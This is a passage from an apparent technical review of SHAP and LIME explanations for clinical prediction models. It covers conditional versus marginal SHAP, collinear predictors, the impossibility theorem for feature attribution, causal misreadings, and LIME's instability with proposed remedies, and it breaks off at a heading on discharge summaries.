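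The conditional result is useless to an engineer who wants a list of the model's inputs, but it can help an auditor. If the developers have excluded a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, conditional SHAP can show that other inputs carry the same information, though according to the paper an ordinary correlation analysis can also show this.

In the paper's loan example, the researchers replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, a form of deletion test. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when features were ranked by marginal SHAP. This result was almost guaranteed, because the marginal SHAP values of a linear model measure exactly how far the output moves when a feature is set to its average.

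In the more informative gene example, the researchers used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than marginal SHAP did, because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal SHAP did about as well when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

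Even for questions about the data, conditional SHAP does not identify causes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) warns of collider bias, an association that appears between two unrelated things once their common effect is known. Suppose two unrelated diseases raise the same blood marker, and a model predicts the first disease from the marker and a record of the second. Among patients with a raised marker, those with the second disease are less likely to have the first, because the second already explains the raised marker. The second disease can then get a negative SHAP value even though it does not protect against the first.

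Clinicians and developers who examine a risk score mostly want to know what the model used. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends the marginal version for that purpose, and the kidney example supports this. The recommendation is safest for models that give sensible predictions for unusual combinations of measurements. A linear model does so by construction, but a large ensemble of trees may not.

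### Collinear predictors in clinical studies

Predictors are collinear when one of them can be calculated exactly or almost exactly from the others. Many people believe that SHAP solves the problems collinearity causes in regression. Treister-Goltzman (2025) makes this claim in *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States*. The study used 33 candidate predictors of the rate of low birth weight in 35 cities over 13 years, so each observation is a city in one year, not a patient. Treister-Goltzman acknowledges that many predictors, such as poverty and crime, could be highly correlated, but calls the SHAP ranking "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity" on the grounds that SHAP averages over every order in which features can join the model and that its values add up to the prediction.

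Both versions of SHAP average over all the orders in the kidney example, and the credits add up to 2 in both, but the two versions divide the credit differently. Neither property determines how the software should fill in the value for poverty when it has only the value for crime.

The study's results also give reason for caution. Its four best models had similar accuracy, explaining 79% to 82% of the variation in the test data, but their most influential predictors differed. Only the rate of chlamydia infection was influential in all four. Poverty, racial segregation, prenatal care and single-parent families were influential in three. Some of this difference was unavoidable because one model used only four predictors. Poverty was not one of them, yet that model predicted about as well as the others.

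In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026) handle the same problem much better. They studied 1,961 middle-aged and older people in Mexico and predicted which of them had a slow walking speed, a weak grip or poor balance. Their 20 predictors overlapped heavily. They included four blood pressure measures, two of them calculated from the other two, as well as height, weight, body mass index, and body mass index multiplied by age.

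The best model was a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The team could vary the penalty over several orders of magnitude with almost no change in accuracy. This gave them many models that were about equally accurate but divided the credit differently among collinear predictors.

With the kidney markers, for instance, a second model might output the average of the two instead of marker 1 alone. The two models' outputs would have a correlation of about 0.97, and both would be 2 for the patient in the example. Marginal SHAP would assign the markers 2 and 0 in the first model but 1 and 1 in the second. Both explanations would be correct, since the models use different inputs. Conditional SHAP would change much less, from 1.1 and 0.9 to 1 and 1, because it depends more on the data and less on the particular model.

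Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues used a strongly penalised model for their explanation because such a model spreads credit among correlated predictors. Its AUC was 0.749, against 0.751 for the prediction model. They stated that they used marginal SHAP. They also bootstrapped the rankings by refitting the model to 1,000 random samples of their participants, drawn with repeats allowed. Age ranked first so consistently that its 95% interval ran from 1 to 1. Body mass index ranked 12th, with an interval from 8 to 20, so its exact place in the lower part of the list is very uncertain. Overall agreement between the rankings was 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect, across the 50 models from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Reporting only that figure would have hidden the uncertainty about body mass index.

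### What the remedies fix

*Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* (Yang and Liu, 2026) recommends three measures for cancer models: grouping highly correlated features, using conditional SHAP where feasible, and reporting bootstrapped confidence intervals. The second is doubtful as general advice, because conditional SHAP gives credit to features that the model does not use, which would make it a worse choice for a team auditing its model.

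Grouping is the most useful of the three. Aas and colleagues suggest clustering features by how strongly their rankings agree across the training data, then adding up the SHAP values in each cluster. The two kidney markers together get 2 in either version, so the disagreement disappears. The versions can still disagree when features in a group are correlated with features outside it. Aas and colleagues sorted the 28 features of a mortgage default model into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most in the conditional version lowered it most in KernelSHAP.

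Which features go in each group matters too. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues added up their SHAP values by domain, but they put body mass index among the body measurements and its product with age in a separate group of interaction terms, so the credit for body mass was still divided between the two. The timing of the grouping also matters. In the example with the duplicated lactate result, adding the two conditional values afterwards gives lactate 0.27, while treating both entries as one feature from the start restores the original 0.30.

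When measurements are grouped, the total does not show which one the model uses. If a laboratory changes its method for kidney marker 1, the hospital needs to know that the model depends on that marker and not on marker 2.

Reporting the version takes almost no effort, and readers can't safely guess it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard in Shapley-based explanation. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal form by default. Under the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, authors state such choices, including how they define an absent feature. Readers who know the version can tell whether a bar for marker 2 means that the model used that marker.

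Bootstrapped intervals show how much the values depend on the particular patients in the sample. They would have been useful in the low-birth-weight study, which gives a ranking without intervals, so readers cannot tell which positions are secure. The intervals do not reflect the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP. With enough patients, the interval for the unused kidney marker would be narrow in both versions, around 0 in marginal SHAP and around 0.9 in conditional SHAP. If every refit uses the same penalty, the intervals also leave out equally accurate models with a different penalty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* examined two packages that estimate conditional importance, shapr and xplainfi, and found that neither supplies confidence intervals with an established probability of containing the true value.

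## What a SHAP value does not say about changing a feature

A SHAP value compares a patient with a reference group, but readers often take it as a forecast of what would happen if a measurement changed. In marginal SHAP, the version in common use, a positive value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the predicted risk, and a value of zero does not mean that the model doesn't use the feature. This is true even of a model with a single feature. Readers tend to draw these mistaken conclusions when they take literally a description like the one in *Decoding the genomic symphony*, a review of research on brain disorders, that SHAP "helps explain how variable changes influence model predictions".

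### A positive value and a falling risk

Suppose a model computes a risk score from blood potassium alone. Low and high potassium are both dangerous, so the score is (potassium − 4)². One patient has a level of 3.0 and a score of 1. Three reference patients have levels of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, so their scores are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which average about 0.17. Because potassium is the only feature, its SHAP value is the patient's score minus that average, or +0.83. The SHAP value is positive, but raising this patient's potassium to 3.5 would cut the score from 1 to 0.25.

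A second patient, with a potassium level of 5.0, also has a score of 1 and a SHAP value of +0.83. Raising the level to 5.5 would increase the score to 2.25. The two patients have the same SHAP value, but their potassium would have to change in opposite directions to lower their scores.

A SHAP value can mislead a reader about the effect of changing a feature, even if the reader also considers where the patient stands relative to the reference group. The first patient's potassium is below the average of 4.0 and adds to the score, so the reader would expect raising it towards the average to help. That reasoning works here and for any linear model. It fails for a patient at 3.8, who has a score of 0.04 and a SHAP value of −0.13. The reader would conclude that slightly low potassium protects this patient and that raising it would do harm, but raising it to 4.0 would lower the score to 0.

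### A value of zero in a model that uses the feature

The second inference fails in the earlier linear model, where each unit of lactate adds 0.05 to the predicted risk. A patient with a lactate of 3 has a SHAP value of 0 for lactate because 3 is the reference average, but a rise to 5 would still add 0.10 to the predicted risk.

Looking at a whole cohort solves the problem for linear models, because other patients have values above or below 3. Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values over many patients and discard the features with the smallest averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove that this can also fail, because a feature's SHAP value can be zero for every patient in the data even when the output depends on that feature.

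Their example uses data arranged in a ring, but a smaller one works as well. Suppose tests A and B can each be low, normal or high, and every patient has exactly one abnormal result, with the four possibilities equally common. The model scores these patients +1 if A is high, −1 if A is low and 0 if A is normal. It would score a patient with two abnormal results −3 if A were high and +3 if A were low, but no such patients exist.

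For a patient with a high A and a normal B, the SHAP value of A is the average of its contributions when added first and when added second. If A is added first, the software combines the high A with the B result of every background patient. Half of those B results are normal, which gives a score of +1, and half are abnormal, which gives −3, so the average output falls from 0 to −1. If A is added second, the output rises from 0 to +1. The two contributions cancel, so the SHAP value is 0. It is also 0 for patients with a low or normal A. An analyst going by these values would discard test A, the only test that separates the patients who score +1 from those who score −1.

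Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled patients have two abnormal results, and their SHAP values for A are −2 or +2, which raises the average absolute value from 0 to 0.5. After shuffling, a small average does justify discarding a feature, and the proof covers both exact SHAP values and KernelSHAP's estimates. A large average is less conclusive, because the feature may matter only for combinations of values that no real patient has.

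### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that when the model may be flexible, no way of reading SHAP values can rule out examples like these, even if they are rare.

They treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user has one patient's attribution and wants to choose between two descriptions of how the model's output responds when one feature changes slightly, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Any rule that uses the attribution to choose is a test. Its specificity is the probability that it chooses the first description when the first is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it chooses the second when the second is true. Each probability is for the worst case, meaning the model that fits the true description but makes the test least likely to choose correctly.

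The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the values add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's value depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the slopes of the output along a path from a baseline input to the patient's data. Bilodeau and colleagues expected a similar result for conditional SHAP but left it to future work.

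There are also two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and some background patients must lie outside the small range in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include models that behave in the specified way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The result is then:

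specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and specificity of 50% each. A rule with a sensitivity of 90% has a specificity of at most 10%. So no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than random guessing.

In the potassium example, the SHAP value of +0.83 depends on the model's output at only four levels (3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5). Another model could give the same four outputs, and so the same SHAP value, whether its output rises or falls between 3.0 and 3.2. The general proof shows that any response near the patient can go with any SHAP value, including zero. It fixes the output near the patient and tilts the function further away until the average over the background patients gives the desired SHAP value.

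The slope of the output at the patient's own value does not depend on background patients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, which SHAP is not guaranteed to do. At a potassium level of 3.0 the slope is −2, which correctly indicates that a small increase lowers the score. The slope is a poor guide to large changes, since the score is back to 1 at a level of 5.0.

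### Experiments on eight datasets

The worst case might never arise in practice, since nobody designs a clinical model to defeat SHAP. To test whether it does, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of shellfish) and three standard image collections. Average accuracies were between 80% and 100% on the seven classification tasks.

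For 20 test cases, they moved one feature at a time up or down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output at 20 points. This gave them the true answers to two questions: whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down, and whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions, using 40 different cut-offs.

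SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. Results were similar for movements anywhere from 1% to 50% of the range.

The test of direction is harder for SHAP to pass than it looks, because it used only the sign and size of the attribution, not whether the patient's value for the feature was above or below average. In a linear model with a positive coefficient, raising the feature always raises the prediction, but patients below the average get negative SHAP values and patients above it get positive ones, so SHAP would score near chance on this test even there. The experiments are good evidence against the common reading of the sign, but weaker evidence that SHAP values contain nothing useful about direction. None of the datasets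 was clinical, and all the models were neural networks, whereas many clinical risk scores use ensembles of trees.

A calculation in the same paper avoids this weakness. It uses models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, and a case at x = 1. The proof assumes a background average of 0 for x, so the case is above average and a positive attribution should mean that the output rises with x. If the background average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. For example, with n = 2, a = 1 and a background average of 0.6 for x², the slope at x = 1 is +1 but the attribution is −0.6.

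### Which models escape

The theorem concerns what a SHAP value can guarantee, not how often a reading of it is wrong. A user who knows more about the model can infer more. For example, if the model is linear, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the difference between the patient's value and the average gives the feature's coefficient, unless that difference is zero.

Most clinical models lie between linear models and unrestricted ones. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much a user learns from an explanation when the type of model is known. They start with all models of that type that give the same prediction for the patient, then keep only those that also give the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this makes the set less flexible, measured by how well its models can fit random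 labels.

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth, given enough data points in the measure. A deep tree can fit almost any data without changing the few outputs that determine one patient's SHAP values. SHAP is also uninformative for sums of single-feature functions if each function is a tree of unlimited depth. In such a model, the SHAP value is exactly the feature's contribution relative to its average, but it doesn't show how that contribution would change if the feature changed. The result for shallow trees is modest, because any reduction in flexibility, however small, counts as informative. Neither result directly settles whether SHAP is informative for a clinical ensemble that adds up hundreds of shallow trees.

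A scatter plot shows more points on the curve, with a dot for each patient, the measurement on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues use such plots in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* to see how a model responds to each feature. For patients with potassium levels from 3 to 5, the plot would be U-shaped with its lowest point at 4, which would show that more potassium does not always raise the score. If potassium interacts with other features, patients with the same level can have different SHAP values, and the overall trend may not hold for a particular patient.

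### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model on altered inputs. For example, one can find out whether a potassium level of 3.5 would give the first patient a lower score by running the model once more with that value.

Checking whether the score responds anywhere between 3.0 and 3.5 takes a few more runs. If the score cannot change by more than 2 per unit of potassium, six runs at intervals of 0.1 are enough to reveal any change larger than 0.1, because no level in the range is more than 0.05 from a tested one. The method in the paper instead tests randomly chosen levels and concludes that the model uses the feature if the output ever changes. It gives no false alarms, and the probability of missing a real response falls towards zero as the number of runs grows.

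The number of model runs needed to test a change rises steeply when several features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels of a watermark on an image, and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the combinations that move the output are not at the edge of the range tested. If they lie in a corner, by the same argument, the test would need about a thousand times as many runs.

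The output of a tree ensemble changes in jumps, so no limit on the rate of change applies. But an engineer can read every potassium threshold from the trees and test one level between each neighbouring pair, which gives the model's complete response to potassium for that patient. The altered records can still be unrealistic, like the artificial patients in marginal SHAP.

### Eligibility criteria for cancer trials

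Bilodeau and colleagues take their clinical example of overinterpreting a Shapley value near zero from research on drug trials. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues used Shapley values to judge which rules for admitting patients matter. Their program, Trial Pathfinder, uses health records to emulate completed trials in non-small-cell lung cancer. For the patients selected by each set of criteria, it computes the hazard ratio for survival, which is the death rate with the treatment divided by the death rate with the alternative. A criterion's Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio when that criterion is added to the others. Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival".

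The impossibility theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it requires a feature with a range of possible values, and a criterion either applies or does not. The Shapley values here also divide a hazard ratio among criteria, not a trained model's prediction among a patient's features.

Dropping a criterion whose Shapley value is zero can still change the hazard ratio, because opposite effects can cancel in the average. Suppose the ratio is 0.80 with no criteria, 0.75 with a limit on liver enzymes, 0.78 with an age limit and 0.83 with both. The liver criterion lowers the ratio by 0.05 if it is added first and raises it by 0.05 if it is added after the age limit, so its Shapley value is zero. But dropping it when both criteria are in use would lower the ratio from 0.83 to 0.78.

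Recomputing the hazard ratio without a criterion directly measures the effect of dropping it. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for relaxed criteria as a whole. The number of eligible patients roughly doubled, and the hazard ratio moved by an average of 0.05. Two reviews disagree on the direction. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* describes a fall, which would mean a larger benefit from treatment, while *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes a rise. The change is small either way, which supports admitting more patients better than the near-zero Shapley values do, but it doesn't show that any single criterion is harmless to drop.

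### The model's response and the patient's response

Running the model with a potassium level of 3.5 gives the score for an altered record, but giving the patient potassium is a different intervention. The treatment may affect other measurements, and the low level may only be a sign of another problem that potassium would not treat.

The model in *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients* (Ferreira and Elvas, 2026) predicts an abnormal heart rate 75 minutes ahead. One of its inputs is the pulse rate, which has a correlation of 0.94 with the heart rate. Editing that input, like deleting asthma from a patient's record, could change the prediction without changing the patient's condition. Ferreira and Elvas warn that their SHAP values describe associations within the model and are not evidence of causes.

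Dillon and colleagues, who include SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg, demonstrate the problem by simulating 10,000 customers who may renew a subscription. They wrote the simulation, so they knew the true effects. SHAP linked larger discounts to fewer renewals, although discounts slightly increased renewals in the simulation. This happened because the simulated sales staff gave the largest discounts to customers who needed the product least, and the model had no direct measure of need.

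Doctors likewise give more treatment to sicker patients, so a helpful drug can have a positive SHAP value in a model that predicts death. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* cites a model for 52,554 intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections. Sedative use was among its most influential features. Doctors often sedate patients who need a ventilator, so a model could use sedation as a sign of severe illness whether sedatives help, harm or make no difference.

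*Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence*, a study of lung nodules, comes close to misreading SHAP values as causal effects. The researchers reduced the patients' data to a set of underlying factors and trained models to predict from them whether a nodule was malignant. They then averaged only the positive SHAP values for each factor and called the result its "patient-specific causal effect". They worked within a stated causal model and compared the top 20 factors with a reference list of causes, but the causal claim depends on that model's assumptions, which SHAP cannot test. Leaving out the negative values also hides the direction of the effect. In a linear model, a protective factor has positive SHAP values in patients who have less of it than average, so the calculation could present it as a cause of cancer.

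Estimating a causal effect requires a different analysis. In the subscription example, advertising had no effect on renewals, but SHAP gave it a positive one because spending followed product use and recent upgrades. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning instead. They trained one model to predict advertising from those other features and another to predict renewal from the same features, then tested whether the two models' prediction errors were related. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The method worked because the data included everything that influenced both advertising and renewal. Hospital records may not be as complete. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment partly because of how ill the patient looks, and the record may not show this.

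## LIME: fitting a simple model around one patient

LIME runs a model on thousands of altered copies of one patient's record, then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* with the example of a model that predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what they know about flu.

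Padmanabhan and colleagues list LIME as a way to find out why a patient received a particular prediction. Its explanation depends heavily on which altered copies of the patient's data the software makes and how much weight it gives each one.

### The algorithm

LIME needs only the model's outputs, not its internal workings. For each patient, the software takes four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the patient's data, each with some features changed at random.
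2. It runs the complex model on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger for copies closer to the patient.
4. It fits a simple model to the outputs, and copies with larger weights count for more in the fit.

The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

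πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the complex model, x is the patient and z is an altered copy. z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros, with a one for each part of the original that remains. L is the sum, over all the copies, of the squared difference between the two models' outputs multiplied by the copy's weight πₓ(z). D is the distance between the copy and the patient, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has 0.02.

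Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations with up to K features and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best K features would take too long, so they select features with the lasso, a regression that sets some coefficients to zero, and then refit the remaining coefficients without the lasso penalty. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

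### What an altered copy is

An altered copy of a clinical note is the same note with some words deleted. "Patient denies chest pain" might become "Patient chest pain", which has the opposite meaning.

LIME divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and greys out some of them. It can attribute the model's prediction only to these patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a label that no single patch can explain. A medical equivalent would be a model that recognises a hospital by the overall brightness of its X-rays.

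A table has no obvious equivalent of deleting a word. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the standard software's default method. The software divides each feature's range into four bins, each containing a quarter of the reference patients. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. It then records a one if the value is in the same bin as the patient's own, and a zero otherwise. The explanation therefore gives a score to a range, such as "lactate between 1.5 and 2.5".

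The distance in this version depends only on how many features have moved to a different bin. If a bin starts at 1.5, lactate levels of 1.49 and 1.51 count as different, while 1.51 and 2.49 count as the same. The default neighbourhood is also very wide, so the fit is only loosely local. Garreau and von Luxburg give the width as √(0.75 × number of features), which gives a copy that differs from the patient in every feature a weight of 0.51. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as 0.75 × √(number of features), which would make the weight 0.41.

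The software also samples each feature independently, so it creates the same kind of unrealistic patients as marginal SHAP. *Regional Explanations* (2026) identifies this as a source of inconsistent explanations.

### Local fidelity

Local fidelity is how closely the simple model reproduces the complex model's outputs near the patient. Researchers usually measure it with the weighted error L or with R², the share of the variation in the complex model's outputs that the simple model accounts for.

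Suppose a model outputs 1 when lactate is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and a patient has a lactate of 1.5. An analyst fits a straight line to lactate without bins. If all the altered copies lie between 1.25 and 1.75, every output is 0. The line has a slope of 0 and no error, so the explanation is that lactate does not matter.

Now suppose the analyst uses three equally weighted copies across a wider range:

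| Lactate in the copy | Complex model | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.83 |

The line now has a slope of 0.5 and an R² of 0.75, and the explanation is that lactate matters a great deal. Both calculations are correct, because the output does not change with small changes in lactate around 1.5 but does change when lactate rises by one unit. The reader cannot tell which of these facts an explanation describes unless it includes the width of the neighbourhood.

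A high R² shows that the simple model reproduces the outputs for these copies, with these weights. LIME's coefficients can still misrepresent the model's local behaviour if the neighbourhood is wrong for the reader's question, although *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, takes a high R² to mean that they represent it well. The fit can also be worst for the patient being explained. The line in the table predicts 0.33 for the patient, whose actual output is 0, and this error is the largest of the three. R² doesn't show whether the copies resemble real patients. In the narrow setting, it is undefined because the outputs do not vary.

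A low R² is a sign that a weighted sum cannot describe the model in that neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too non-linear, even close to the patient, for a faithful linear explanation, and suggested showing users an estimate of the fit.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also tested it on models whose important features were known. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to classify book and DVD reviews, using at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find the features a simple model uses, but weaker evidence that it can do so for the complex models that need explaining.

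Replacing the straight line with a more flexible model can improve the fit. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), linear LIME had a fidelity of 0.297 on Californian house prices, while a tree-based version reached 0.960. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* found a smaller error with a non-linear version on diabetes data. But even a perfect fit would not locate the threshold in the lactate example, because a decision tree with a single test could match all three outputs with its threshold anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5.

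### Why two runs can disagree

Because LIME makes its copies at random, two runs on the same patient can give different explanations. In the lactate example, the slope would be 0 if all the copies happened to fall below 2, but not if one were at 2.5.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs on breast cancer data. They trained a forest of 500 decision trees and explained its prediction for one case 100 times, each time using 1,000 perturbed copies of the case and selecting five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs. The lasso makes this instability worse because, when two features are almost equally useful, small differences between samples determine which one it selects.

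### What LIME converges to

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the random variation disappears as the number of copies grows. Their theorem covers the default software for tables, without feature selection and without the small penalty that the software puts on large coefficients. It requires only that the complex model's outputs stay within some limits. Each coefficient then settles on a fixed value. For a very wide neighbourhood, their formula reduces to a difference between two averages:

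coefficient = average output for copies in the patient's bin − average output for copies in the other bins

Some consequences are reassuring. A feature the complex model does not use gets a coefficient of zero, and a small change in the model's outputs changes the explanation only slightly. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a similar formula for text and finds that LIME's explanations make sense for linear models and simple decision trees. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME's coefficients for a smooth image model resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each patch.

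Binning can make the coefficients misleading even when the model is linear. Suppose lactate is spread evenly between 0.5 and 4.5 in the reference patients, and each unit adds 0.05 to the predicted risk. The four bins then have averages of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A patient with a lactate of 2.4 is in the second bin, and the other three bins average 2.67, so the coefficient is 0.05 × (2 − 2.67), or −0.03. A patient at 2.6 is in the third bin and gets +0.03. The two patients are almost identical, and more lactate always raises the risk in this model, but the first patient's explanation shows lactate lowering it.

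With five bins instead of four, both patients fall in the middle bin, from 2.1 to 2.9. Its average is 2.5, the same as the average of the other four bins, so the coefficient is 0 for both patients. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect with a linear model of ten features. When they changed from four bins to five, all ten coefficients moved close to zero for a case in the middle of the range.

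Patients who fall in the same bin for every feature get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the complex model gives them different risks. Some programs, such as the R package iml, do not use bins. A paper that reports only "LIME" therefore leaves out whether it used bins, a choice that can change the sign of a coefficient.

The width of the neighbourhood can have similar effects. In a non-linear model of wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that one coefficient changed sign as the width changed. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), reports a more extreme case in a simplified version of LIME. The model being explained was 10x₁ − 10x₂, so its two features had equal and opposite effects. LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, and the second coefficient disappeared at a width of 0.53.

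Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide neighbourhoods for the default software, partly because very narrow ones shrink every coefficient towards zero. Wide neighbourhoods make the results steadier, but they move LIME away from its purpose of describing the model near one patient.

### Remedies for instability

The simplest remedy is to make more copies. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that chooses the number automatically. Each time the lasso is about to select a feature, the program tests whether the leading candidate would probably still be ahead of the runner-up in a new sample. If not, it estimates how many copies are needed and starts again. The program also needs an upper limit, because no number of copies can separate two equally important features.

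Using more copies removes only the random variation. With a million copies, LIME would still give lactate a slope of 0 if it sampled between 1.25 and 1.75, and it would still give opposite signs to the patients at 2.4 and 2.6 if it used four bins.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed repeating the explanation and measuring how well the runs agree. Their Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, taken over every pair of runs. If each run selects five features and two runs share four, that pair scores 80%. The Coefficients Stability Index takes, for each feature, the share of pairs whose 95% confidence intervals for its coefficient overlap, then averages these shares over the features.

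The coefficients index is lenient because wide intervals can overlap even when the coefficients differ. Coefficients of +0.10 and −0.10 count as stable if each has a margin of error of 0.15, although they have opposite signs. Visani and colleagues tested the indices on Italian loan data, where running LIME ten times and computing both indices took about ten seconds for one customer. They warn that agreement between runs does not guarantee that the explanation is close to the complex model.

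They also found that LIME worked poorly with large numbers of features. For a credit model with 100 variables, many of LIME's coefficients were small and almost all were similar in size. As the number of features grows, the copies' distances from the original become more alike, so the weights no longer separate near copies from far ones. The team reduced the model to 20 variables before using LIME. That would be a severe restriction for a system like Prescience, which has thousands of features.

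*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020), a second paper from the same group, deals with the width of the neighbourhood. On simulated data, wider neighbourhoods gave more stable coefficients but a lower R². The analyst sets a minimum R², and OptiLIME searches for the widest neighbourhood that achieves it.

The team applied it to a model trained on the same US health survey data as Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model. With a target R² of about 0.9, an extra year of age added 3.56 points to a 65-year-old's predicted risk score but only 0.79 points to a 49-year-old's. The younger person needed a narrower neighbourhood to reach the target, which made the explanation less stable. Each search took at least two minutes.

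OptiLIME makes the compromise visible, but the analyst still has to choose the minimum R². In the lactate example, a minimum of 0.7 would allow the wide setting and a minimum of 0.9 would rule it out, so the choice could determine whether lactate appears to matter.

### A version without random copies

Zafar and Khan (2019) removed the random sampling in *DLIME*. Their deterministic version groups the training patients into clusters, finds the cluster containing the nearest neighbour of the patient being explained, and fits a linear regression to the real patients in that cluster. They tested it on three medical datasets of 699 breast cancer cases, 583 liver patients and 80 hepatitis patients with complete records. For each dataset and model, they explained the prediction for one randomly chosen patient ten times.

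They measured disagreement with the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of features two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. A distance of 0% means that both explanations selected the same features. These are the averages for ordinary LIME:

| Dataset | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9% | 58% |
| Liver disease | 18% | 55% |
| Hepatitis | 16% | 39% |

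The figures for LIME are a useful warning, especially for neural networks, though each comes from a single patient. DLIME scored 0% every time, but this shows very little. It has no random step, so it must give the same answer whenever it runs on the same data, as would a program that always listed the first five columns of the table.

Zafar and Khan did not test whether DLIME's explanations were faithful to the models, and there are reasons to doubt that they were. They used two clusters for every dataset, so the larger cluster contains at least half the training patients and is hardly a local neighbourhood. The hepatitis data left only 64 training patients, split between the two clusters, with up to 19 features to fit. Visani and colleagues point out that the regression may approximate the complex model badly where there are few training cases. Zafar and Khan's published pseudocode adds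 to the doubt because it doesn't list the complex model as an input, although they describe fitting the regression to that model's predictions.

DLIME uses real patients, which avoids impossible combinations of measurements. But its perfect stability is not a reason to prefer it to LIME without a test of fidelity.

### LIME on discharge summaries

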